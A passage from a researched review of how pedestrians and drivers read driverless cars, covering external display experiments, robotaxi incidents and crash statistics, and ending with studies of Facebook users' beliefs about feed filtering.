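It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the explanation, because everyone received it after 15 crossings in front of a car that had stopped every time and never went faster than 8 km/h. Practice alone would probably have produced some of the improvement. A comparison group that made all 20 crossings without the explanation would have shown how much. Even if the explanation works as well as it seems to, most pedestrians will never get one.

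### Projections and eyes

Before the virtual reality experiment, Xu and colleagues showed videos of six designs to 12 people, half deaf or hard of hearing and half researchers, designers or other specialists. The group ranked a pulsing light best, closely followed by text and a pedestrian symbol. A projection on the road came fourth and a smiling mouth on the bumper fifth. A small light below the windscreen came last. It pointed at the pedestrian to show that the car had detected her.

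That last result is some evidence against the expectation that a sign of detection should help most when a car's movement is unclear. But a small light may be hard to interpret in a video, and viewers have no reason to worry about whether the car has seen them. Twelve people are also too few to settle the question.

A projection can show pedestrians where a car will stop before it gets there, which most other displays can't do. The one in the videos was a rectangle of arrows on the road ahead of the car, and its far edge settled on the stopping point. But pedestrians have to look at both the road and the car, and earlier research found that projections divide people's attention in this way.

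Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026), in *From Passersby to Placemaking*, added decorative designs, including waves projected on the ground, to a light band and showed them in virtual reality to 25 people in a pedestrian area. People who found the designs more attractive also tended to feel safer. Safety ratings in this field may therefore partly measure how much people like the display.

Eyes on a car are meant to show what it is paying attention to, as a driver's eyes sometimes do. In *i-EyFuze*, Sejima (2026) mounted a dome-shaped screen showing an eye on a small mobile robot that stood in for a car. In one version, the pupil showed a grey silhouette of the pedestrian from a live camera. Thirty students compared this version with a plain eye and with the silhouette alone, and chose which made them feel more strongly that the vehicle had recognised them.

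The combined version won 40 of its 60 comparisons, the plain eye 34 and the silhouette alone 16. But the combined version beat the plain eye by only 17 to 13, which could easily be chance. The experiment shows which picture makes people feel seen, but because the eye appeared only after the vehicle had stopped, it does not show whether an eye would help someone decide if an approaching car is going to stop. One advantage of a live silhouette over the smiling face in Nottingham is that it shows each pedestrian that the camera has picked them out.

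### Describing the car or directing the pedestrian

A message on the outside of a car can describe what the car is doing ("stopping") or tell the pedestrian what to do ("walk"). Researchers call the first allocentric and the second egocentric. Most reviews recommend describing the car, but Izquierdo and colleagues cite experiments in which people found instructions less ambiguous, and they chose red and green for that reason. These positions may not conflict. When one pedestrian faces one car, "walk" can mean only one thing, whereas she has to work out from "stopping" that she can cross. Problems with instructions begin when there are more people or more cars.

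Suppose a driverless car has stopped in the near lane of a two-way street for a woman on the kerb, and a sign on its front reads "WALK". A van with a human driver is coming the other way at 36 km/h and is 10 metres from where she wants to cross. Each lane is 3.4 metres wide and she walks at 1.4 metres per second, so she needs almost two and a half seconds to cross the lane in front of the stopped car. The van covers 10 metres every second, so "WALK" is good advice for her because the van will be gone before she reaches the middle of the road.

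The sign was right for the woman, but a man on the opposite pavement who reads it and crosses could be killed, because the first lane he has to cross is the van's. If he steps off the kerb immediately, he will be 1.4 metres into the lane when the van arrives one second later. If the van's driver takes a second to react, the van will travel the whole 10 metres before the driver touches the brake.

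The word "STOPPED" would be true for both of them. The man might still conclude that he can cross, but that would be his own inference, and a glance at the van would correct it.

The software could wait to show "WALK" until the other lane is clear, but it would have to predict what every nearby driver will do for as long as the slowest pedestrian needs to cross. People in Xu and colleagues' focus groups also worried about who would be liable if the advice was wrong, and one said that the choice had to be the pedestrian's. Designers could instead aim the message at one person, but only 13 of the publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed look at how to do this.

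*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment in virtual reality, found the same problem on multi-lane streets. When only the cars in one lane had displays, instructions misled pedestrians significantly more often than descriptions of the car did. Instructions on cars in the second lane also misled people more often.

*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) examines linking automated vehicles' displays so that a pedestrian learns about the traffic as a whole. Its analysis of collisions in the experiment suggests that linked displays can reduce misreadings. They could help the man in the example only if the van were connected too.

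### How displays can do harm

#### Signals that contradict the car

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, tested instructions in virtual reality with 32 people in Shanghai. In one scenario, an automated car approached at 7 metres per second and showed "WALK" when it was 25 metres from the pedestrian, but it began to brake only at 15 metres. For about 1.4 seconds, the pedestrian saw an instruction to cross in front of a car still travelling at full speed.

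In this case the car did stop, so a pedestrian who trusted the sign was not harmed. But if she learns to trust a sign that comes on before the car slows down, she can't check it against the car's movement. The sign could instead have come on when the car started to brake, as Izquierdo and colleagues' green light did.

#### Relying on the signal instead of the traffic

Sun and colleagues also tested a car that didn't give way and showed "DON'T WALK" from the same distance. In both scenarios, a car with a human driver was approaching in the other lane. Participants rated their attention to the traffic around them from 0 to 10. The average rating fell from 7.3 without a display to 6.3 with "WALK", and from 7.1 to 6.0 with "DON'T WALK".

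For trials in which the automated car didn't give way, the researchers also calculated the time gap between when the pedestrian and each car would have reached the point where their paths crossed. A small gap means a near miss. "DON'T WALK" tended to widen the gap between the pedestrian and the car that displayed it, but it narrowed the gap between the pedestrian and the car in the other lane. This is the clearest evidence of over-reliance in these experiments, although participants were told to cross as quickly as they could, which probably made them take more risks than usual.

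The team's remedy was to show the message only when pedestrian and car seemed to misunderstand each other. The software estimates how much one of them would have to speed up or slow down to reach the crossing point at the same moment as the other. If the car will be there in *T* seconds, and the pedestrian is *d* metres away and walking at *v* metres per second, her required acceleration is:

*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*) / *T*²

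Suppose a car will reach the point where its path crosses a pedestrian's in four seconds, and she is three metres from that point, walking at 1.4 metres per second. She would cover 5.6 metres in that time, so *a*, the acceleration she would need to arrive together with the car, is about −0.3 metres per second squared. She would have to slow down, which suggests that she will go first. A large positive number would suggest that she will wait. The software does the same calculation for the car, using cutoffs learned from 275 real encounters filmed by drones. It turns on the display if both seem likely to wait or both seem likely to go.

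When the car gave way, people started moving after an average of 4.8 seconds with this selective display, compared with 5.4 seconds with the display that came on at a fixed distance and 6.9 seconds with no display. They paid about as much attention to the traffic as they did without a display. When the car didn't give way, the selective display came on in only 17 of 32 trials, because in the others the software estimated that the car and the pedestrian already understood each other. The result is promising, but Sun and colleagues were testing their own design, and a wrong guess about a pedestrian's intentions could be more serious on a real street.

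#### Failures

A display can fail by staying off or by staying on. If Colley and colleagues' light band stays dark when the car is giving way, a pedestrian who knows the system will probably wait a few seconds longer, until the car has stopped. If the band keeps pulsing while the car drives through, she may step out in front of it. A display that switches itself off when the software detects a fault would make some of the dangerous failures harmless.

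A light strip that signals only by turning red or green is of little use to someone who can't tell the two colours apart. People in Xu and colleagues' focus groups asked for text or a symbol alongside the light for this reason, and also so that one signal would remain if the other broke.

People can also disagree about what a red light means. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, half the participants thought that red, combined with other signals, reinforced a warning to be careful, and half thought it conflicted with the rest of the message because red meant danger or stop. On Izquierdo and colleagues' car, a passer-by might not know whether the red light meant that she should stop or that the car was about to stop.

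### Does a driverless car need a display?

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou of Delft University of Technology have set out the arguments for and against external displays, which Tran and colleagues summarise. The main objection is that pedestrians already rely on how vehicles move, so they don't need a display when the driver's seat is empty. The observations in Leeds, Athens and Munich support this, as does the Stanford experiment.

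Supporters of external displays reply that people can misjudge a car's movement, since a car that slows down may be giving way, approaching cautiously or looking for a parking space. They add that a display can replace eye contact. The critics have better evidence for ordinary encounters, because at normal urban speeds pedestrians can seldom see a driver's eyes before deciding whether to cross. The supporters' argument is stronger for slow, ambiguous encounters. The drivers in Colley and colleagues' deadlock had no movement to judge, and the light got them going sooner.

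Critics also argue that a display draws pedestrians' attention away from the traffic and encourages them to rely on it too much. Sun and colleagues' results support this for instructions that come on at a fixed distance. In Xu and colleagues' study, participants spent about a second less looking at the automated car when it showed text or a symbol. That would be encouraging if they used the time to check the other lane, but nobody measured whether they did.

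Another objection is that designers have proposed many kinds of display, and each creates new problems. Text only works for people who know the language, lights have to be explained, and sounds get lost in traffic noise. Tran and colleagues answer that regulators could agree on a minimal set of signals and leave the rest open. They point out that turn signals and brake lights were optional additions to hand signals before they became standard.

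De Winter and Dodou note, in favour of displays, that people want them. That is true of people who have just taken part in an experiment about displays, and no one in Xu and colleagues' study ranked the car without a display first. This preference suggests that displays would make people more comfortable, but it is weak evidence that they would make anyone safer. Izquierdo and colleagues' participants felt more confident with the light even when it didn't change what they did.

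Besides signalling stop or go, displays can show that software is driving, so pedestrians don't need to look for a nod from someone in the front seat. This is probably the easiest benefit to get, because the message is the same for everyone who sees it and doesn't depend on what other cars are doing.

The most ambitious argument for displays is that they could make a driverless car better at communicating than any human driver, because the car could announce its decision to stop before it had visibly slowed. But an early signal is useful only if people believe it before the car's movement confirms it, which is when a mistake would be most dangerous. A pedestrian who trusts a "WALK" sign on a car still travelling at full speed could be hit if the sign is wrong.

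Tran and colleagues think the debate should be about when a display helps, whom it helps and what form it should take. They compare the dispute with the one over pedestrian signals that make sounds for blind people. Even organisations of blind people in the United States once disagreed about whether those signals were necessary, and the debate gradually moved on to which junctions needed them. Brake lights may be a better model for designing the displays. They come on when the driver presses the pedal, so they show what the car is doing, mean the same to everyone behind it and seldom contradict its movement.

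## Driverless taxis in service

Driverless taxis show how people respond when software decides how hard a car brakes, how long it waits and when it sets off again, which hidden-driver studies and virtual reality can't. Waymo's taxis now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). At that volume, an awkward moment that occurs on one ride in a thousand happens about 500 times a week.

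The evidence comes from videos, interviews, news reports and company statistics. Videos show in detail how a misunderstanding unfolds but not how often it happens. Interviews cover months of encounters but rely on people's memories. Crash statistics cover millions of miles but leave out misunderstandings that don't lead to a crash.

### The family at the kerb

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from the back seats of self-driving cars. Their paper, *The Halting Problem*, won a best paper award in 2023 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the clips in detail.

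A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, waiting to cross where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on. The car stops next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

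The video shows what everyone did, but not what the family thought or what the software registered. These are the likeliest readings on each side:

| What happened | What the family probably understood | What the software probably registered |
|---|---|---|
| The car slowed down | The driver has seen us and is offering to let us cross | Four people at the kerb who might walk out |
| The adults waved the car on | We are turning down the offer | The same four people, two of them moving their arms |
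| The car stopped for 11 seconds | The driver insists | People at the kerb who still might walk out |
| The family and the car both set off | We accept, but now the driver has changed his mind | Nobody had crossed for 11 seconds, so the car could go |

The family took the stop as an answer to their wave. With a human driver they would have been right, because a driver who stops after being waved on is usually insisting that the pedestrians go first. For the software, probably nothing had changed since the car first slowed down. As the car stood there, the family could grow surer that it was waiting for them, while the software became more likely to predict that they wouldn't cross.

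Brown told the university that the car stops to avoid hitting pedestrians but ends up driving into them because it doesn't understand their signals. In this clip, the family got out of the way in time. The car did miss the wave, as Brown says, but it could have avoided the problem without understanding gestures. If it had moved off after a second or two, the family would have let it pass. Once it had stood still for several seconds, it could have pulled away very slowly, giving them time to see it moving before they stepped out.

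The passenger was the only person who could explain what had happened. He apologised as a driver would, although he had not been driving.

Because enthusiasts choose which videos to upload, the collection can't show how common such scenes are. Some probably wanted to show how well the cars drove, and others may have picked dramatic moments. The footage also dates from 2023 or earlier, and companies have changed their software since then. The close analysis is still good evidence of how a misunderstanding develops when neither side does anything unreasonable.

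### Why stopping isn't neutral

The family's confusion began when the car stopped. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown reports that stopping was the most common response to an unusual situation in the team's recordings. Some of these situations were ordinary, such as another driver being slow to enter a junction or a traffic cone being slightly out of place.

Brown thinks this happens because the software sorts the world into a few categories, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It classes someone marching in a demonstration and someone running after a bus as pedestrians, but a human driver would expect them to behave very differently. In a new situation, a human driver uses judgement, whereas the software can only guess or stop. Stopping can create a hazard if the car is in front of a fire engine.

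Even when nobody is in danger, people have to work out why a vehicle has stopped. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, describes an airport cleaning robot that halted in the middle of the path of a couple and a mother with her child. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way before they arrived. They couldn't tell why it had halted or for whom, so they walked around it, one group on each side. This took them a few extra steps, but going around a stopped vehicle on a road can mean entering another lane.

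Timing causes trouble at four-way stops, which are common in American cities. Every driver has to stop, and the one who arrived first goes first. Brown told Stockholm University that self-driving cars stop and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car and stop again, so the other driver can't tell whether they are going.

Suppose another driver waits two seconds for a driverless car to take its turn, but the software needs two and a half seconds to start moving. The driver concludes that the car is letting her go and sets off. Half a second later, the driverless car sets off too, detects her and brakes. She sees it move and brakes as well. Both cars are now stopped, and if each waits as long as before, the same thing will happen again. Human drivers usually avoid this loop because one of them edges forward early and the other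 holds back.

Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who works with Brown, studied the same problem by riding self-driving shuttle buses and filming the people around them. She found that sudden halts frustrate people in a hurry, even when halting is the safest option from a technical point of view. She argues that there is no "time-out mode" in human interaction, and that a vehicle should accelerate quickly if people make room for it.

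That advice would have helped the family, but it carries a risk. If the software mistakes a parent pointing out a bird for one waving the car on, the car will drive towards people who are about to cross. It is reasonable for companies to favour caution, because waiting too long wastes a few seconds, while going at the wrong moment can injure someone. They can still make the car's hesitation less confusing, for example by having it slow down earlier and set off more gently.

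### What people who meet the cars often say

The videos show single encounters. To learn what people do once driverless cars are part of their daily lives, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and their colleagues interviewed 52 people in US cities where such cars operate. They recruited seven through a Reddit forum about self-driving cars, two through those people's friends and contacts, and the rest through an agency. Of the 34 who gave details of their encounters as pedestrians, 26 met the cars at least once a week.

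| What people described | Number of 52 |
|---|---|
| Making eye contact with human drivers | 31 |
| Making eye contact with an automated vehicle | 9 |
| Using hand signals or body movements with human drivers | 20 |
| Using hand signals or body movements with an automated vehicle | 7 |
| Going by how the vehicle moved | 17 |
| Being more cautious around automated vehicles | 19 |
| Letting the vehicle pass first | 17 |
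| Taking advantage of the vehicle's caution | 10 |
| Seeing one stop or get stuck and block the way | 27 |
| A near miss or collision with one that kept its speed | 8 |

Each count is the number of people who mentioned a subject, not a measure of how common it is, because a person who never mentioned waving may still wave. The interviewers also asked directly about eye contact and hand gestures, which probably raised those counts.

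Even so, far fewer people mentioned eye contact with automated vehicles than with human drivers. Some of the nine knew that nobody was there. One still looked for a person's eyes and explained, "It's probably the way I'm programmed." Another described people who wave at the cars although there is nobody to make eye contact with. These people aren't necessarily mistaken about the car and may be acting out of habit. But 26 of the 52 knew little or nothing about how to communicate with the cars, and 20 weren't sure whether the cars had detected them.

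The 17 people said they let the cars go first, whereas almost everyone in the Stanford experiment crossed in front of the car with the hidden driver. This may be because the Stanford car stopped where it had to, while the interviews covered every kind of encounter, including those where a car was still approaching or the person was driving. What people say about their caution may also differ from what they do, as it did at Stanford.

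One person who met a driverless car at night said they stopped and waited because it was dark. They may have assumed that the car, like a human driver, needed light to see, although its lidar works just as well in the dark. But a careful pedestrian would also wait for a human driver at night, so this one remark is weak evidence of that assumption.

Experience changed some people's behaviour. One interviewee makes eye contact with human drivers or raises a hand to show that she is crossing, but does neither with automated vehicles because she has ridden in so many that she is sure they will stop. Another said that "they stop even when you don't want them to stop." Riding in a car lets people see how it treats dozens of pedestrians in one trip, which may teach them more than occasionally crossing in front of one. Nineteen people expressed trust in the cars' abilities and 19 expressed distrust,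 with some expressing both.

Some of the distrust had little to do with driverless taxis. Twenty-eight people mentioned media reports or stories about fatal crashes, mostly involving Tesla's driver assistance. One interviewee said a Tesla had rear-ended her car on a freeway while its driver was asleep, and that police had to wake him. Nordhoff and colleagues count this among the eight near misses and collisions, so that figure covers both driverless taxis and driver assistance. A passenger asleep in a driverless taxi is no danger to anyone, but an onlooker who can't tell the taxi from a car with driver assistance has good reason to be alarmed.

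People also differed in how angry the cars made them. Seventeen said the cars made them or others angrier, mostly when one got stuck or hesitated at a junction. Ten said they were less angry than with human drivers. One of the ten explained that "there's nothing there to be angry at", and another had stopped making rude gestures. This second group seems to have stopped treating the car as a person, at least when it annoys them.

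### Bluffing and blocking

Ten of the interviewees described people taking advantage of the cars. Drivers cut in front of the cars when changing lanes. One person said that if you wait until the last second and step off the kerb, "that's enough to stop them." A cyclist in a bicycle lane noticed that cars run by Cruise, a company that then competed with Waymo, would never pass, and rode slower and slower for fun until a car behind came to a complete stop. Researchers call such deliberate interference "griefing", and Tran and colleagues list it among the new behaviours that field studies have found around automated vehicles.

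These people predict the car correctly, and better than the cautious pedestrians do. They are playing chicken, a game in which two parties head for the same spot, each wants the other to give way, and both badly want to avoid a collision. The game works only while each side believes the other might not stop.

A rough calculation shows what happens when that belief goes. Let *W* be the time a pedestrian saves by stepping out in front of an approaching car, *C* the cost to her of a collision measured in the same units, and *p* the chance that the car won't stop. Stepping out is worth it to her if:

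*pC* < *W*

Suppose a pedestrian would save five seconds by stepping out in front of an approaching car instead of waiting, and being hit would be as bad for her as losing two months, or about five million seconds. She will step out only if she thinks the car fails to stop less than once in a million times. Few people would believe that of a driver they don't know, but someone who believes that driverless cars always stop will step out every time.

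*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes an experiment on this game with a real self-driving vehicle. Volunteers had to make 20 crossings around it. They were told that, like a human driver, it would change its speed to let them pass or to try to pass in front of them. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of walking pace, and the volunteers had to take small steps to match it. The problem is difficult to study because the vehicle must never hit anyone, and the volunteers can guess this. A driverless taxi company has the same problem, since it can hardly let the public think that its cars might not brake.

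The belief that the cars always stop can be wrong, partly because braking takes distance. A car travelling at 40 km/h on a dry road needs nearly eight metres to stop, even if it brakes hard and immediately, at 8 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian steps out five metres in front of it, no software can prevent the car from hitting her.

The second is that companies change how their cars drive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (December 2025) described Waymo cars bending traffic laws and "getting impatient with pedestrians". A regular passenger said that the cars would pass closer to another car than a human driver would. More assertive driving should reduce the hesitation at junctions that Brown and Pelikan criticise. But a pedestrian who learned from a hundred crossings that the cars hang back can't see that the software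 has changed, so a belief that was correct when she formed it may now lead her to misread the cars.

Some people oppose the cars more openly. Fourteen interviewees described resistance, including criticising the cars on social media, taking other routes to avoid them, protesting against them and attacking them.

### Honking at a car with no driver

A driver blocked by another car will often honk, expecting someone to hear it, understand it and feel pressure to move. Five interviewees said they honked at automated vehicles. One didn't know whether a honk would "awaken some technology", and another said the cars don't respond at all. Tran and colleagues mention honking at automated vehicles as another new behaviour that researchers have studied.

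A driverless car may stay still after a honk because its software didn't detect the sound, or detected it but didn't link it to a particular driver. The car may also be stopped for a reason that honking can't remove, such as a person in front of it whom the driver behind can't see. A human driver would soon make the reason clear by moving, gesturing or honking back, but a driverless car gives no answer, and the driver behind can easily mistake its silence for stubbornness.

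Driverless cars can also honk. Cruise, which no longer runs taxis, explained in *To honk or not to honk that is the question* that it had taught its cars in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix to honk when another driver seemed about to make a mistake. It presented this as a polite warning. Brown's 2024 claim that driverless cars can't use gestures, a horn or a glance to clear up a misunderstanding was therefore already too broad about the horn.

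The horn caused a different problem in a Waymo car park in San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). The cars honked at one another at all hours and woke the neighbours, though there was nobody in the cars to warn. One neighbour found it funny at first. He was most frustrated that he couldn't go down and talk to anyone, which made complaining feel like "yelling into the void".

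Passengers notice missing signals too. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one user complained that the cars don't follow drivers' unwritten conventions, such as flashing the headlights in thanks or honking briefly before a blind bend. Another said that human drivers watch for small cues, such as a car's brake lights going off, and get ready to move before it does. These users understood the cars but felt that they shared the road poorly with other drivers.

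### Who got it wrong?

An encounter can go badly because people misread the car, because the software misjudged people, or because something simply failed. A clearer signal on the car would help only in the first case. Reports often don't contain enough detail to tell these causes apart, and in the case of the family at the kerb, the family misread the car and the software also misjudged the family.

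#### People misread the car

Misreadings alone rarely make the news because the car usually stops. The interviewees who looked for eye contact with an empty car, or who weren't sure whether it had detected them, mostly lost a few seconds. The danger is greatest when someone takes a stopped car as permission to cross, as the family did, or relies on a car to stop when it can't.

Gestures from passengers and operators make this harder to learn. A handful of times, one interviewee made eye contact with or gestured to the person in an automated vehicle, who waved her through and held the vehicle back. She was probably right to rely on that, because the person seems to have been an operator who could control the vehicle. She would be wrong to rely on a passenger's gesture from a driverless taxi in the same way.

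#### The software misjudges people

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Fortune reports that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Most drivers would understand patrol cars blocking the way as an order to stay behind them, even without a sign. The software may have treated them as slow vehicles to overtake, or it may have recognised them as patrol cars but failed to work out that the road ahead was closed. Either way, the car made the mistake, and nobody outside it had misread anything.

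*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) had already listed numerous cases of automated vehicles entering closed roads and emergency scenes, and argued for a definition of safety that goes beyond collisions. Researchers who study external displays have paid little attention to such places. Only three of the 620 publications that Tran and colleagues collected deal with construction workers or emergency crews.

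In October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco made a worse mistake after another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. After stopping, it tried to pull over to avoid blocking the road and dragged her about 20 feet. Brown observes that a human driver who could no longer see the person he had hit would know that she hadn't disappeared, and would get out to check. The taxi tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions, because its software had her position wrong.

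Close calls are harder to classify. A jogger told Nordhoff and colleagues about crossing a side street when a car turned into it without slowing. A cyclist described a car that never stopped. She said that with a human driver she could have made eye contact, yelled or rung her bell, "and something would have happened", but here she felt powerless. In both cases, the software may have missed the person, or detected them and calculated that the car would pass safely. Neither person could tell which from the road, and a close pass would be frightening even if the calculation was correct.

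#### Something fails

Some stoppages have little to do with either side's expectations. Fog is common in San Francisco, but in 2023 it made driverless cars there overreact, stop and block traffic, according to the University of Copenhagen. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that Waymo cars had caused chaos in the city during a mass power outage. A power cut puts out traffic lights, so everyone at a junction has to work out by eye who goes first, which Brown found self-driving cars do badly.

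In March 2026, Axios reported that a Waymo car had blocked paramedics on their way to a mass shooting in Austin. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites the report in its discussion of the "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle must reach when it can't or shouldn't continue. The case shows why the term can mislead, since a stopped car that poses little risk on a quiet street poses a great deal to a patient whose ambulance is behind it.

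Any of these failures lasts longer when there is no driver. A paramedic can shout at a human driver to reverse or drive onto the pavement. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that Cruise had remote staff in Arizona, several hundred miles from San Francisco, who stepped in only when a car's software sent a request for help. They didn't steer the cars or watch them continuously. If the software didn't detect that the car was in the way, people standing beside it couldn't use it to call for help. The city's emergency services had complained dozens of times about blocked roads before the dragging.

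Twenty-seven of the 52 interviewees mentioned cars that had stopped or got stuck, more than described a near miss. People may notice stuck cars most because they stay in view for minutes, while a near miss lasts a second or two. One interviewee was riding in a Waymo that stood in a crosswalk through a full traffic light cycle while people outside asked what it was doing. Another saw a car stop in the middle of a junction to wait for a driver who wanted to turn left but couldn't.

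### What crash rates leave open

These cases come from a service whose overall crash record is good. Fortune reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure depends on how Waymo matched roads and conditions, and the company benefits from a favorable result. But the gap is so large that it would probably shrink, not disappear, under a somewhat different comparison.

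The 82% figure shows that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on the measure that matters most to a pedestrian, but it doesn't show whether people understand them. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, five of which begin with one road user misunderstanding another. Waymo's cars would have 18 over the same distance. The figure would be the same whether none of those 18 began with a misunderstanding or a quarter did, which would be four or five crashes, almost as many as with human drivers.

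In this example, misunderstandings can't cause more than 18 injury crashes, because there are only 18 in total. So misreadings of Waymo's cars can't be injuring people at anywhere near the overall rate that human drivers do.

Below that limit, good braking can keep many misreadings out of the crash statistics. If a pedestrian steps out because she wrongly thinks a car is waiting for her, and it stops within a metre, no crash is recorded. If a driverless car reacts faster than a human, people may even be able to misread it more often without getting hurt. A crash rate would also leave out the scene with the family, the blocked ambulance in Austin and the cars in the freeway closure.

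The opposite mistake is to treat every awkward video as evidence that the cars are dangerous. Human drivers also fail to notice waves, block junctions and set off at the same time as each other, but hardly anyone films them. To find out whether people misread driverless cars more often than they misread human drivers, researchers would need to count near misses and hesitations for both kinds of car on the same streets. The companies' cameras record much of this data for their own cars.

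### Signals on cars in service

Companies' cars have far fewer ways to communicate than laboratory prototypes. Google, where Waymo began, filed the first known patent for an external display in 2013 under the title "Pedestrian Notifications", according to Tran and colleagues. More than a decade later, the best-known display in service is the roof dome that Waymo has tried out in the United States. Most of the driverless fleets that companies have publicly documented in China seem to have no special display, so people there have to rely on the cars' movements and ordinary lights.

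Driverless taxis in the United States also use ordinary lights for much of their communication. When Nordhoff and colleagues asked how the cars communicate, 33 of the 52 interviewees mentioned turn signals, headlights or hazard lights. These signals are familiar from other cars, but they don't show whether the car has detected someone. One interviewee, a motorcyclist, was most afraid of a vehicle pulling out because it hadn't detected him, and wanted some reassurance that the vehicle had detected him.

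Thirty people wanted a signal that the car had detected them, and 32 wanted to know what it was about to do. The small group in the laboratory, by contrast, ranked a detection light last after watching videos of it. People who meet the cars in traffic have more reason to care whether they have been noticed. Thirty-six wanted the cars to cooperate more visibly, for example by responding to gestures or telling them to go ahead, although a message telling one person to go ahead can mislead anyone else who reads it. One suggested that Waymo's screens could show a digital hand wave.

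Sixteen people thought that explicit messages were unnecessary because the cars drive so cautiously, and eight thought people would need displays only until they came to trust the technology. Both views depend on the cars continuing to drive cautiously. If Waymo's cars have become more assertive, pedestrians can no longer assume that a car will wait for them, so a signal that it is giving way becomes more useful.

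People also disagreed about sound. Twenty-seven liked the idea of hearing the cars approach, since electric cars are quiet, while 11 worried about noise. A sound can alert people who aren't looking, including blind pedestrians, but it can also disturb people trying to sleep nearby, as Waymo's neighbours in San Francisco found.

Because some fleets have displays and others don't, researchers could run a test that isn't possible with a headset. They could film how long pedestrians hesitate in front of cars with and without displays that have already stopped at junctions. They would have to allow for driving style and local habits, since a pedestrian in a Chinese city may cross in front of any car sooner or later than one in Phoenix. The simplest way would be for one company to switch off the display on half of its cars in the same city.

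## Surveys and interviews on what users believe about feeds

Pedestrians can see a driverless car, even if they misjudge what it will do, but in 2013 many Facebook users didn't know that software was choosing which of their friends' posts they saw. When a friend's posts didn't appear, some of these users attributed it to the friend.

### Blaming friends for missing posts

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The sample roughly matched the US population in gender, age, race and income, but was not random. The interviews ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space.

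The interviewers asked participants to imagine that a friend named Sarah had posted something visible to all her friends, then asked whether it would appear in their feeds. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) were sure it would, because they didn't know that Facebook left anything out. When they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the study shows that it was common not to know about the filtering, but not exactly how common.

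The researchers then showed participants FeedVis, a tool they had built that listed everything their friends had posted over a period of up to a week and highlighted the posts Facebook had shown them. The length of the full list astonished 15 of the 25. Eleven found that they had been wrong about friends who were missing from their feeds. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post, and a few thought they had left Facebook. Others took their absence as a sign that the friendship wasn't close, including the participant whose remark became the paper's title.

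Eslami and colleagues write in their summary that participants often thought posts were missing because friends had chosen to exclude them. Their counts suggest that the milder mistake of thinking a friend had stopped posting was more common.

Either way, the software had left out the posts, but these users didn't know about the software, so they attributed the silence to their friend's habits or motives. The commuter who takes a taxi passenger's nod for a driver's makes a similar mistake but usually loses nothing by it. A user who decides that a friend has lost interest in her, however, may stop liking and commenting on that friend's posts. Because the software learns from likes and comments, it will then probably show her even fewer of that friend's posts, which seems to confirm her belief.

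### What changed when users saw the hidden posts

Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filtering, were unhappy or angry about what they had missed, especially posts from family and close friends. Participants objected much more to the software's ranking of their friends than to its choice of posts. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends into a different category, such as from "rarely shown" to "mostly shown", but only 17% of the posts. By the end, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filter, often because it had hidden posts such as birthday greetings between other people.

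Thirty participants answered a follow-up email two to six months later. Of these, 21 said they now tried to influence their feeds, for example by sorting posts by date or thinking twice before clicking "like". Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Another felt "less snubbed" when their posts got little response, because they knew many friends had probably never seen them.

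The study had no comparison group, and the researchers relied on self-reports. Participants who had spent one to three hours discussing Facebook's filter may have felt obliged to report some effect, and the ten who didn't reply may have changed less. The study therefore provides better evidence of what people believed before they saw FeedVis than of how it affected them.

Users who learn that Facebook hides posts may also start to blame the software when a friend has in fact stopped sharing things with them. They can check by visiting the friend's page, as a few of the participants began to do.

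### Where folk theories come from

Fifteen of the 40 participants already knew that Facebook filtered their feeds. Most of them had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others. Seven had reasoned that Facebook must leave something out because there was too much to show. Only three had heard about the filter from other people or the news.

These 15 opened Facebook an average of 27 times a day, compared with seven for the others, and all of them had changed at least one feed setting. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people must use the site actively to discover the algorithm, not just look at its output. The link may also run the other way, since someone who knows about a filter has more reason to look for its settings.

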